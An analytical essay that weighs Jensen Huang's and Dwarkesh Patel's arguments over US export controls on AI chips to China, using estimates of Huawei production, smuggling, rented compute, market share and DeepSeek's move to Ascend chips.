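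Governments soon did some of what Huang had asked for. In May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. In September, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents, and the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed later that month to set up a channel for such incidents. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

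The November agreement is the closest thing so far to Huang's idea of agreeing on what not to use AI for. But it covers major military operations, while Patel had asked about hacking, which is easier to deny and harder to check. Bessent did not seem to think talks had made America safe from hacking. In the same interview, he said keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

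These talks also went ahead while America still kept its best chips from China, so the controls did not prevent dialogue, though they may have made it less frank. Some of the mistrust had nothing to do with chips. Semafor, citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic had refused in April to give Beijing access to its withheld model. Cooperating on a hacking tool is hard when revealing how it works could help the other side attack you.

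Amodei and Huang are closer on this than the word "lunacy" suggests. Amodei also expects governments to negotiate over AI, though he wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position and doubts that an agreement to slow down could be enforced. Huang did not discuss enforcement with Patel.

### "A weapon of a kind"

The conversation then turned to whether selling to China would win Nvidia any lasting loyalty there, and grew more heated. Huang complained of a "loser attitude". When Patel offered to move on, Huang told him he didn't have to, adding, "I'm enjoying it." He then called Patel's arguments extreme and "childish", because they assumed that giving China any compute at all would mean losing everything.

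Patel said he had never claimed that. He argued that every additional chip helps because more compute trains a better model. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that every additional sale helps the American technology industry. Patel wouldn't quite agree. He said that if the chips train and run models that can attack software, then compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind."

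That gave up the literal wording of Amodei's comparison but kept its meaning, because Amodei had never thought of a chip as a bomb either.

Huang replied that by the same logic, "you might as well say it to microprocessors and DRAMs" (DRAM is the working memory in computers), or to electricity. This is a good objection to withholding anything that contributes to a weapon, since almost everything does. It is a weaker objection to the actual export controls, which set limits on performance and don't restrict ordinary goods. Patel pointed out that America restricts the technology for making the most advanced DRAM. America also restricts high-bandwidth memory, which is made of DRAM, though Patel didn't mention this. Huang said that the industry sells a lot of DRAM and ordinary processors to China, "and I think it's right."

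Both men accepted that some goods are fine to sell, but neither said how to tell which. A workable test would have to account for how much a product adds to the dangerous capability and how easily the buyer could get it elsewhere. Huang addressed the second point when Patel returned to uranium. He again rejected the comparison and said that Nvidia was selling "a chip that they can make themselves."

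That is a better argument than calling the analogy illogical, but it concerns whether withholding chips would work and doesn't show that the chips are harmless. An American ban achieves little if Chinese factories can make enough good chips, however dangerous the resulting AI might be, but Patel's worry still stands if they can't.

Patel asked why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips if they could make their own. "Because our chips are better," Huang said. Patel took this to mean more compute, and Huang objected that they were better because they were easier to program. Then he conceded, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought America would gain more than it lost, because developers everywhere would keep building on American technology.

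This was a large concession, and Patel followed it by asking whether Huang, leaving the benefits aside, would acknowledge that more compute might have let China build a Mythos earlier, and that this was a potential downside. Huang answered with a different potential downside, that America would give up the world's second-largest market and let Chinese companies grow large enough to set the standard. He may well have thought this the greater danger, but he never said how large he thought the security risk was, so the interview doesn't show how he weighed the two.

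### Frightening the public

Near the end of the discussion of China, Huang returned to nuclear weapons unprompted. If "we scare this country into thinking that AI is somehow a nuclear bomb", he said, and everybody comes to hate and fear AI, "I don't know how you're helping the United States."

He compared this to warnings about jobs. If people hear that AI will replace software engineers, he said, they may not become software engineers, and the country will then run short of them. He said the same of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He argued that AI can take over the task of reading scans without removing the radiologist's job, which is to care for patients. Earlier in the interview, he had recalled predictions from ten years before that radiology would be the first career to disappear, and told Patel that there was now a shortage of radiologists.

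The shortage shows that those forecasters were wrong about demand for radiologists, but not that they caused the shortage. Huang offered no evidence that students had stayed away because of them. The example also fits the nuclear comparison poorly, because Amodei was trying to change a decision about exports. A voter could agree with him about China and still use AI every day or train as an engineer.

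More seriously, Huang was talking about the effects of a belief, which have little to do with whether it is true. If AI could give a government the kind of power Amodei describes, the public ought to know, even if the news is unpleasant. Huang also said the fears were "just not true", but he supported this with the example of jobs, not with anything about hacking or war.

He had been making this case for months. According to TechSpot, he said on the *No Priors* podcast in January that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", but that it was too simple to dismiss either side entirely. He also argued that pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. Gizmodo objected that optimism doesn't reduce the risks by itself. About two weeks after his interview with Patel, Huang told the Special Competitive Studies Project that people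 who warn of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful but that their predictions would backfire, Ma (2026) reports.

After warning about fear, Huang described what he wanted in more moderate terms. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing," he said, meaning that nobody wanted to ship everything to China at all times. He said America should always have the best technology, have the most of it, and have it first, while American companies also compete abroad.

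That was close to existing policy, so it was less of a compromise than it sounds. Trump had already agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China while holding back Blackwell and Rubin, and Huang told Patel, "We've got Vera Rubin for the United States." He asked for regulation that was "more balanced", but he did not say which further chips it should let Nvidia sell.

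## Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power

Amodei's comparison assumes that the buyer lacks the goods and can't easily get them elsewhere. Huang's best answer was that China already has the compute to build the AI that worries Amodei, so a ban deprives Nvidia of a market without protecting anyone. If he is right, the comparison is much weaker, though it still has some merit. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and selling it more would still be a terrible idea.

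Huang argued for the claim in several steps, most of which Patel disputed. He first said that Mythos Preview had needed only "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it". Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, which Huang called "essentially Hopper", and he said that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper. He argued that China could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, since AI work divides well among many chips and China has electricity to spare. He asked why it couldn't connect four or ten times as many, and mentioned Chinese data centres that stand empty with the power already connected. When Patel asked whether China could make enough chips, Huang said that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions", which he said was "way more than Anthropic has".

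He also thought hardware mattered less than Patel supposed. He said that better manufacturing speeds up chips by about 25% a year, while better algorithms can bring a tenfold gain, and that China has half of the world's AI researchers to work on such algorithms.

Patel replied that China had about a tenth of America's processing power and that its chips were behind in memory as well as arithmetic. He expected them to fall further behind as Nvidia moved to 3 nanometres and eventually 1.6. He accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but thought more chips would let it do so sooner and run more copies. Huang said this worry made sense only if China had no compute at all.

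Huang gave no figure for the compute behind Mythos, and Anthropic has not published one. Outsiders therefore cannot directly check the first step of his argument, though the other steps are easier to test.

### Huawei's chip against Nvidia's

Patel said that Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, had between a third and a half of the H200's performance. Huang answered, "They use twice as many."

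Published specifications give a more exact number. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use Huawei's disclosures to put the 910C at 0.76 of an H100. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so matching 1,000 H200s in 16-bit arithmetic takes

1,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1,320 Ascend 910Cs.

The 910C moves about 3,200 gigabytes a second between the chip and its memory, while the H200 moves 4,800. To match the H200s in memory bandwidth, Huawei's customer needs

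1,000 × 4,800 ÷ 3,200 = 1,500 Ascend 910Cs.

The second number matters more when a model is generating an answer, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every word. Patel's lower estimate fits work done with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The H200 runs twice as fast in that format, which the 910C can't handle natively, so the customer would need about 2,600.

The extra power is harder to estimate, but a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia offers a rough guide. Cottier and Bye estimate that it runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power capacity of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the surrounding hardware, so 1,320 chips would need 2 megawatts and 1,500 would need nearly 2.3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million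 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips, which can do as much arithmetic as 15 million H100s, need a little over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, matching the arithmetic of 1,000 H200s takes about 0.7 megawatts. Huawei's chips therefore use roughly three times as much power as the world average for the same work. The gap with the H200 is probably smaller, because the average includes newer, more efficient chips.

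Huang was right on this step. A country with plenty of electricity can replace each H200 with one and a half Huawei chips and connect them. The research group Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best. Huawei already links 384 chips that can all communicate at full speed, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, though Nvidia's individual links are faster. Huawei's next system joins 8,192 chips, but they can't all exchange data at full speed at once, so its performance will depend heavily on the software that divides up the work.

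Huawei's software is much less mature than CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips (Tech Buzz China examines the claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). If that is true, Chinese hardware can now train very large models. Epoch AI had earlier expected Chinese developers to train such models on Chinese chips at extra cost when they couldn't get Western ones, and to prefer Western chips when they could.

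If Chinese chips are "essentially Hopper," they are comparable to Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast, by Cottier and Bye's figures. Huang claimed a far larger difference, telling Patel that Blackwell was 50 times better than Hopper even though its transistors had improved by only about 75%. He took this as proof that design matters more than the process node. But by his figure, Chinese chips would be 50 times worse than what American companies can already buy. The figure originally described energy efficiency, so cheap electricity makes up for part of the gap, but Chinese companies still have to pay for the extra chips. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's newest AI chip, assuming prices of $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. The two are about equal in memory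 bandwidth per dollar.

### How many chips China can make

Huang told Patel that Nvidia was selling China a chip it could make itself. Huawei's 910C is poor evidence for that. According to Epoch, a teardown found that its processors came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei got around the export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's silicon through another company. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban took effect.

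Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch thinks Huawei made the processor smaller because SMIC's large ones too often have defects. The most powerful version does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which is slower than the 910C.

Epoch estimates Huawei's output by working out how many chips the available memory can support. Its median for 2026 is 1.5 million:

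- 750,000 Ascend 950s with a slower, more plentiful kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950s with smuggled HBM

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

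Huang had said that China had "plenty of logic", meaning processors, and plenty of "HBM2 memory". Epoch's work supports the claim about logic for now. SMIC fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Vera Rubin, but memory, rather than logic, limits Huawei's production in 2026. Huang's claim about memory seems to describe the stockpile. Most of the stored Samsung memory was a version of HBM2, and Epoch expects it to run out this year.

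China's memory production is growing fast from a very low level. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

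These forecasts depend on guesses about factories that publish little, and they measure chips' theoretical processing speed. When Epoch uses memory bandwidth instead, Huawei's forecast share for 2028 rises to about 3%. The estimates also leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors, though these have contributed only about a fifth of Chinese-made compute so far. Accounting for these limitations would still leave a large gap.

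Huang's "millions" was on the high side. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production in 2025, its record year, at 800,000 AI chips. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026, two weeks before the podcast. The comparison with Anthropic is also of little use, because it counts chips without considering their speed. Epoch estimates that a single data centre Amazon built for Anthropic already had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, a third of its forecast for Huawei's total output in 2026.

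The Horinger site shows how far Huawei has got with connecting more chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on its roofs, calculated how much heat they could remove, and combined this with Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they examined were likely to be as large or slightly larger. Horinger has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The world record was about 80,000 in August 2024, so one of China's biggest sites has about as much compute as the leading American one had two years ago. The record has since doubled every seven months.

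The empty data centres that Huang mentioned also suggest that China is short of chips. If these buildings have power but no chips, China could immediately use each chip Nvidia sells it. Patel similarly said that, because China has so much energy, more chips would give it more compute.

### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies can also use chips made outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total number of chips available to them, including those they rent in other countries, up to about the end of 2025.

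| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same result. The agreement gives the estimates some support, but ChinaTalk warns that either could be far off. The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counts worldwide.

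Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar picture from customs records. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. (Epoch AI's May 2025 figure for China was 15%, but it measured clusters of AI chips, so the two figures don't show a decline.) The United States therefore has about seven times as much compute as China, so Patel's "one tenth" was a little low. Huang was much further off when he told Patel that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world. If that were true, it would badly undermine his claim that China has plenty.

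Smuggling is the hardest of these to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. The first, based on supply, starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of that total comes from an indictment of employees at the server maker Supermicro and from reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation. Epoch then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, based on demand, multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

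The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling gets caught. Epoch assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records give some independent support for large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

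The number of rented chips is even less certain, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure reflects a lack of data more than evidence of that much renting, but it means China could have considerably more compute than ChinaTalk thinks.

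Huang was right that China has a lot of compute. It is the world's second-largest holder, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power inside the country, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. But by ChinaTalk's count, about two-thirds of the compute Chinese companies can use comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. That weakens Huang's inference, because Chinese companies can use many of those chips only because American companies sold them, smugglers moved them or foreign data centres rented them out. A government that closed those routes could still limit how much compute China has.

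### Shortages and the gap between the models

Patel challenged Huang's claim by citing the founder of DeepSeek and leaders of Alibaba's Qwen models, who have said that a lack of compute holds them back. Huang came close to agreeing when he said, in praise of Chinese researchers, that they invent clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute".

The signs of shortage have grown since. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who don't pay. The same month, the American government moved to stop overseas data centres from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually brings out a major release every six months, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas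 compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that wants chips has a reason to exaggerate its need, so DeepSeek's limits are better evidence of a shortage than Moonshot's forecast. A company with spare capacity would have little reason to turn users away.

Moonshot's case is especially hard to reconcile with Huang's claim, because the company had to rent American hardware to train Kimi K3, one of China's leading models. The vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and these were vital in training the model in the summer of 2026. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports this in *AI*, citing The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

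Yet Chinese models are not far behind. According to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in internal discussions in October that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about three to six months. They thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies completely stopped distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. News outlets soon reported the nine-month figure, including in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That figure is a forecast of what would happen without distillation, and doesn't measure how far the chip shortage alone sets China back.

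A lag of three to six months is surprisingly short for a country with a seventh of America's compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute should need about 17 months to match the rival's current ability. Distillation probably explains part of the difference. American compute is also divided among several competing laboratories, which use much of it to serve customers. Huang's point about algorithms may explain some of the rest, since good researchers can get more out of the chips they have.

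Huang didn't mention that Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, which American companies can then use on far more chips. A better algorithm helps China keep up with a given American model, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having more compute unless China can keep the algorithm secret.

### Enough for one model, or more for every model

Huang argued that a country becomes dangerous once its compute passes some threshold, and that China has already passed it, so more chips change little. Patel countered that each additional chip adds some danger, however many China already has.

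For a single model at a single date, the threshold argument is plausible. Suppose Huawei gave all of Horinger to one training run for 90 days, and the chips spent a third of that time doing useful arithmetic. They would complete about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the level at which the American government proposed in January 2025 to start controlling models. It isn't publicly known whether that is enough for a model like Mythos, but it is a large amount of compute, and China has other sites. If the DeepSeek researchers' estimate is right, the best Chinese models of October 2026 were about as good as the best American ones of April to July. Hunting for software flaws on a small scale doesn't need many chips either, as Anthropic's cheap search of OpenBSD showed.

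But the danger Patel described grows as models improve. By the time China can build this year's model, American laboratories will have a better one, which will probably take more compute, so China could keep reaching each new level later than they do. Even a few months' delay gives defenders more time for repairs.

The amounts at stake are also too large for Huang to treat as a detail. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s are three million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of everything Chinese companies could use and more than three times Huawei's output for the year. Based on Amodei's guess about costs, doubling a country's compute brings each new level of ability forward by about six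 months. This calculation is crude, and the short lag of the Chinese models suggests that the effect may be smaller. Still, six months is as long as DeepSeek's estimate of the whole American lead.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. The research firm estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and rented chips and withdrew the H200 licences. If China already had all the compute it could use, halving its compute relative to America's would hardly matter, and Moonshot would not expect its releases to take twice as long.

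The evidence therefore supports Patel's argument over Huang's for the next few years, but Huang's becomes harder to dismiss after that. Rhodium estimates that even with strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Huang thinks the controls are speeding up that expansion by forcing Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

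## Huang's claim that selling chips keeps the world on American technology

Huang saw Huawei's growth as the main harm the controls did. He wanted developers everywhere, including in China, to build AI on the American tech stack, and he thought that withholding Nvidia's chips would push them onto a Chinese one. Amodei mocked this argument with the line about Boeing. Huang had brought up Boeing himself eight months earlier in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), where he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that was "like Boeing, not the plane, the whole company."

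But he wasn't only complaining about lost revenue. He thought that leaving China would eventually cost America customers in other countries too.

### The five-layer cake

In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026) lists the layers of AI from the bottom up as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure means the land, cooling, networking and other systems that turn thousands of chips into one machine. Applications are the products people use, such as self-driving cars and tools for discovering drugs. Every successful application draws on all the layers beneath it, so it increases demand for chips and power.

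He doesn't always list the same layers. A week after the essay, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he named infrastructure, chips, platform, models and applications, dropping energy and adding "platform". The platform is the important layer for his argument about China because CUDA is a platform, and the essay's list has no separate layer for it.

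Huang uses the cake to argue that America should try to win every layer. In his view, export controls sacrifice the chip layer to protect companies in the model layer, and he asked Patel why he was "so fixated on that AI model". The cake also helps explain why good Chinese models didn't alarm him. According to the essay, DeepSeek-R1, a free reasoning model, increased demand for chips because more people started using AI.

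Huang's argument is reasonable for business but works less well for security, because it treats all five layers as markets. America would lose money and influence if it lost the chip layer, but if Amodei is right, falling behind in models could leave it at another government's mercy. In that case, the layers don't deserve equal protection.

### How the lock-in is supposed to work

The argument starts with the installed base, which is the machines that can already run a piece of software. Huang told Stratechery in 2025 that a larger installed base attracts more developers, whose work improves the applications. Better applications lead to more chip sales, which enlarge the installed base further.

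CUDA has had about 20 years to benefit from this loop. Huang told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in use and that every cloud service offered them, so a developer who writes for CUDA can run the result almost anywhere. Developers also trust CUDA enough to assume, when a program fails, that the mistake is probably in their own code and not in the code underneath. Nvidia's engineers help AI laboratories tune their software, and Huang said this often makes a model run two or three times as fast.

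China matters because so many developers work there. Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers were in China. A month earlier, he had told Stratechery that half of the world's AI researchers come from China, which would include people working abroad. He had pointed out in 2025 that many Chinese researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those researchers will use whatever chips their companies buy, so selling chips to China would influence fewer than half of the world's developers.

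Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. Huang expects the ones developed on Nvidia chips to run best on Nvidia chips, which would give a company in Indonesia that downloads one a reason to buy Nvidia's hardware. He told Stratechery that Chinese models would spread to Southeast Asia, Europe and American industry, and that the American tech stack should be ready "to receive them".

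Huang feared that the same process could work for Huawei. He told Patel that the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". The world would then have open models that ran best on Chinese chips and closed models that ran on American ones. Buyers in India, the Middle East and Africa might choose the free models and the chips that ran them best, and Chinese companies would set the standard. So Huang was only slightly relieved when the Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule, which had restricted sales to much of the rest of the world. He told Stratechery that this fixed about 10% of the problem and that Nvidia's absence from China was the other 90%.

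Huang's one precedent was the American telecommunications industry. He told Patel that policies like the ones Patel was defending had driven it out of most of the world, "to the point where we don't control our own telecommunications anymore." He didn't name a policy or a company, so the claim is hard to check. Chhabra had drawn the opposite lesson from 5G.

### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that sales would create lasting loyalty. He said that Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple sold excellent phones there, but Chinese companies built their own and came to dominate both markets.

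Huang replied, "We are not a car." A driver can easily change brands, but software ties people to a type of computer. He cited x86 and ARM, the families of processor designs behind most PCs and phones, which have lasted because replacing them takes enormous time and effort. This is a good answer about Tesla, but he didn't address the point about Apple, which is a closer parallel because developers write software for the iPhone too.

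Patel also pointed out that large AI laboratories already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Earlier in the interview, Huang had dismissed Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend", and said that without it neither Trainium nor the TPU would be growing at all. This time he replied that switching takes a lot of work and that models tuned for Nvidia don't run better elsewhere. He told Patel to think about customers in the Middle East and the global south, who would want a model to work "out of the box".

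That distinction helps his case, because Anthropic can pay engineers to rewrite its software for a new chip and a small company in Kenya probably can't. But Patel had already suggested why the difference might shrink. AI is getting good at writing low-level code for chips, because it can immediately test whether each attempt is correct and how fast it runs. If AI does more of this work, switching will get easier for small customers too.

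If developers can easily move models between chips, Chinese developers have little reason to stay with Nvidia, which weakens Huang's hope that chip sales will keep them there. It also weakens his fear of models that DeepSeek tunes for Huawei, because Nvidia can adapt those models to its own chips. Patel said he believed in Nvidia's engineers and thought they would manage this. Huang answered that AI was about more than this kind of tuning, and added, "We're going to do our best."

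Patel said that Huang seemed to be making two incompatible claims: that Nvidia's chips were so much better than Huawei's that they would win, and that China could do exactly the same thing without them. Huang said it was obvious that without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have."

He was right that this isn't a contradiction, at least for sales. A Chinese customer who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, even if the chip is worse. But that customer ends up with less compute or pays more for the same amount, which is the purpose of the controls.

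Patel's last objection was that even if Chinese companies made do with 7-nanometre chips at home, buyers abroad could choose Nvidia's much newer ones. He argued that a model would have to suit Huawei's chips extraordinarily well to make up the difference. Huang replied that design and software matter more than the process node, and that China would not stay at 7 nanometres.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

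Nvidia has lost customers in China. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Huang as saying Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls shut it out. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites figures from the market research firm IDC that put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025, or about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, including about 812,000 from Huawei.

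Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The brokerage Bernstein had put Nvidia's share at only 40% for 2025 and expected a far steeper fall in 2026.

| Period | Source | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Huang | about 95% | not given |
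| 2025 | IDC | 55% | about 20% |
| 2025 | Bernstein | about 40% | about 40% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% | 28% |
| 2026 (forecast) | Bernstein | about 8% | about 50% |

The two firms disagree so much that they may be counting different things. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300. Nvidia can't legally sell either of these Blackwell chips in China. If IDC counted them, part of Nvidia's remaining share comes from chips that reached China despite the export controls.

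IDC's numbers also allow a rough test of whether Chinese chips replaced the American ones. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, so it had previously shipped

678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.2 million.

It therefore lost sales of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, an increase equal to about half of that loss. Most other Chinese suppliers grew too. The whole market totaled about 2 million chips, the same as in an average half of 2025.

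So Chinese buyers were getting roughly as many chips as before, which fits Huang's claim that they would buy elsewhere. Whether they were getting as much compute depends on which Nvidia chips they lost, because the H20 was much less powerful than the H200.

Share of sales may also be a poor guide to whose chips are used for the most demanding work. Li (2026) makes this distinction in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Moonshot, for example, depended on rented American hardware to train Kimi K3.

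### DeepSeek comes out on Huawei

Huang's warning came true in at least one sense nine days after his interview appeared, when DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters had reported in February that DeepSeek was giving Huawei and other Chinese companies, but not American chipmakers, early access so that they could tune their hardware. DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers, according to Baptista of Reuters.

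Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 versions, whereas DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips had failed. DeepSeek didn't say which chips had done the rest. It had trained its earlier V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's. Others have since used Huawei's systems to post-train V4 models, as *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes. Post-training means further adjusting a trained model's numbers to improve its behaviour.

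So far, though, the release hasn't tied users to Huawei. Three other Chinese chipmakers, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, supported V4 on the day it came out, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence got V4-Flash running on more than eight kinds of chip, as EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told Reuters that DeepSeek's models could perform about as well on Nvidia's hardware as on Huawei's. This is much closer to Patel's expectation that an open model would run on anything than to Huang's fear of two separate worlds.

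Su did see a benefit for Huawei inside China. DeepSeek's popularity had encouraged Huawei to tune its chips for the model, which made it easier for other Chinese companies to build on Chinese hardware alone, the same feedback loop that Huang describes for Nvidia.

Huawei also lacked the chips to take full advantage of it. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for the larger V4-Pro as for V4-Flash, which it blamed on a shortage of high-end compute. It said the price could fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in quantity later in the year. Huawei can't supply enough chips for DeepSeek's own service, so it is unlikely to equip India and the Middle East soon.

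### What it costs to move a model

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what it takes to run a large model on Huawei's chips. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, used 16 Ascend 910 chips for two jobs. In one, V4-Flash graded twenty other AI models' answers to questions about values and safety. In the other, Yu used a version of V4-Flash that could also interpret images.

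Neither job worked at first. Yu had to make twelve source code changes to the software that connects the chips to a popular program for running models. Some fixed crashes at startup, and one fixed an error that silently corrupted the output when Yu split the model between two groups of chips. Yu also turned off several features that would have made the system faster, because they produced wrong results or crashed. Even then, the chips sometimes failed under heavy use, and the program needed restarting.

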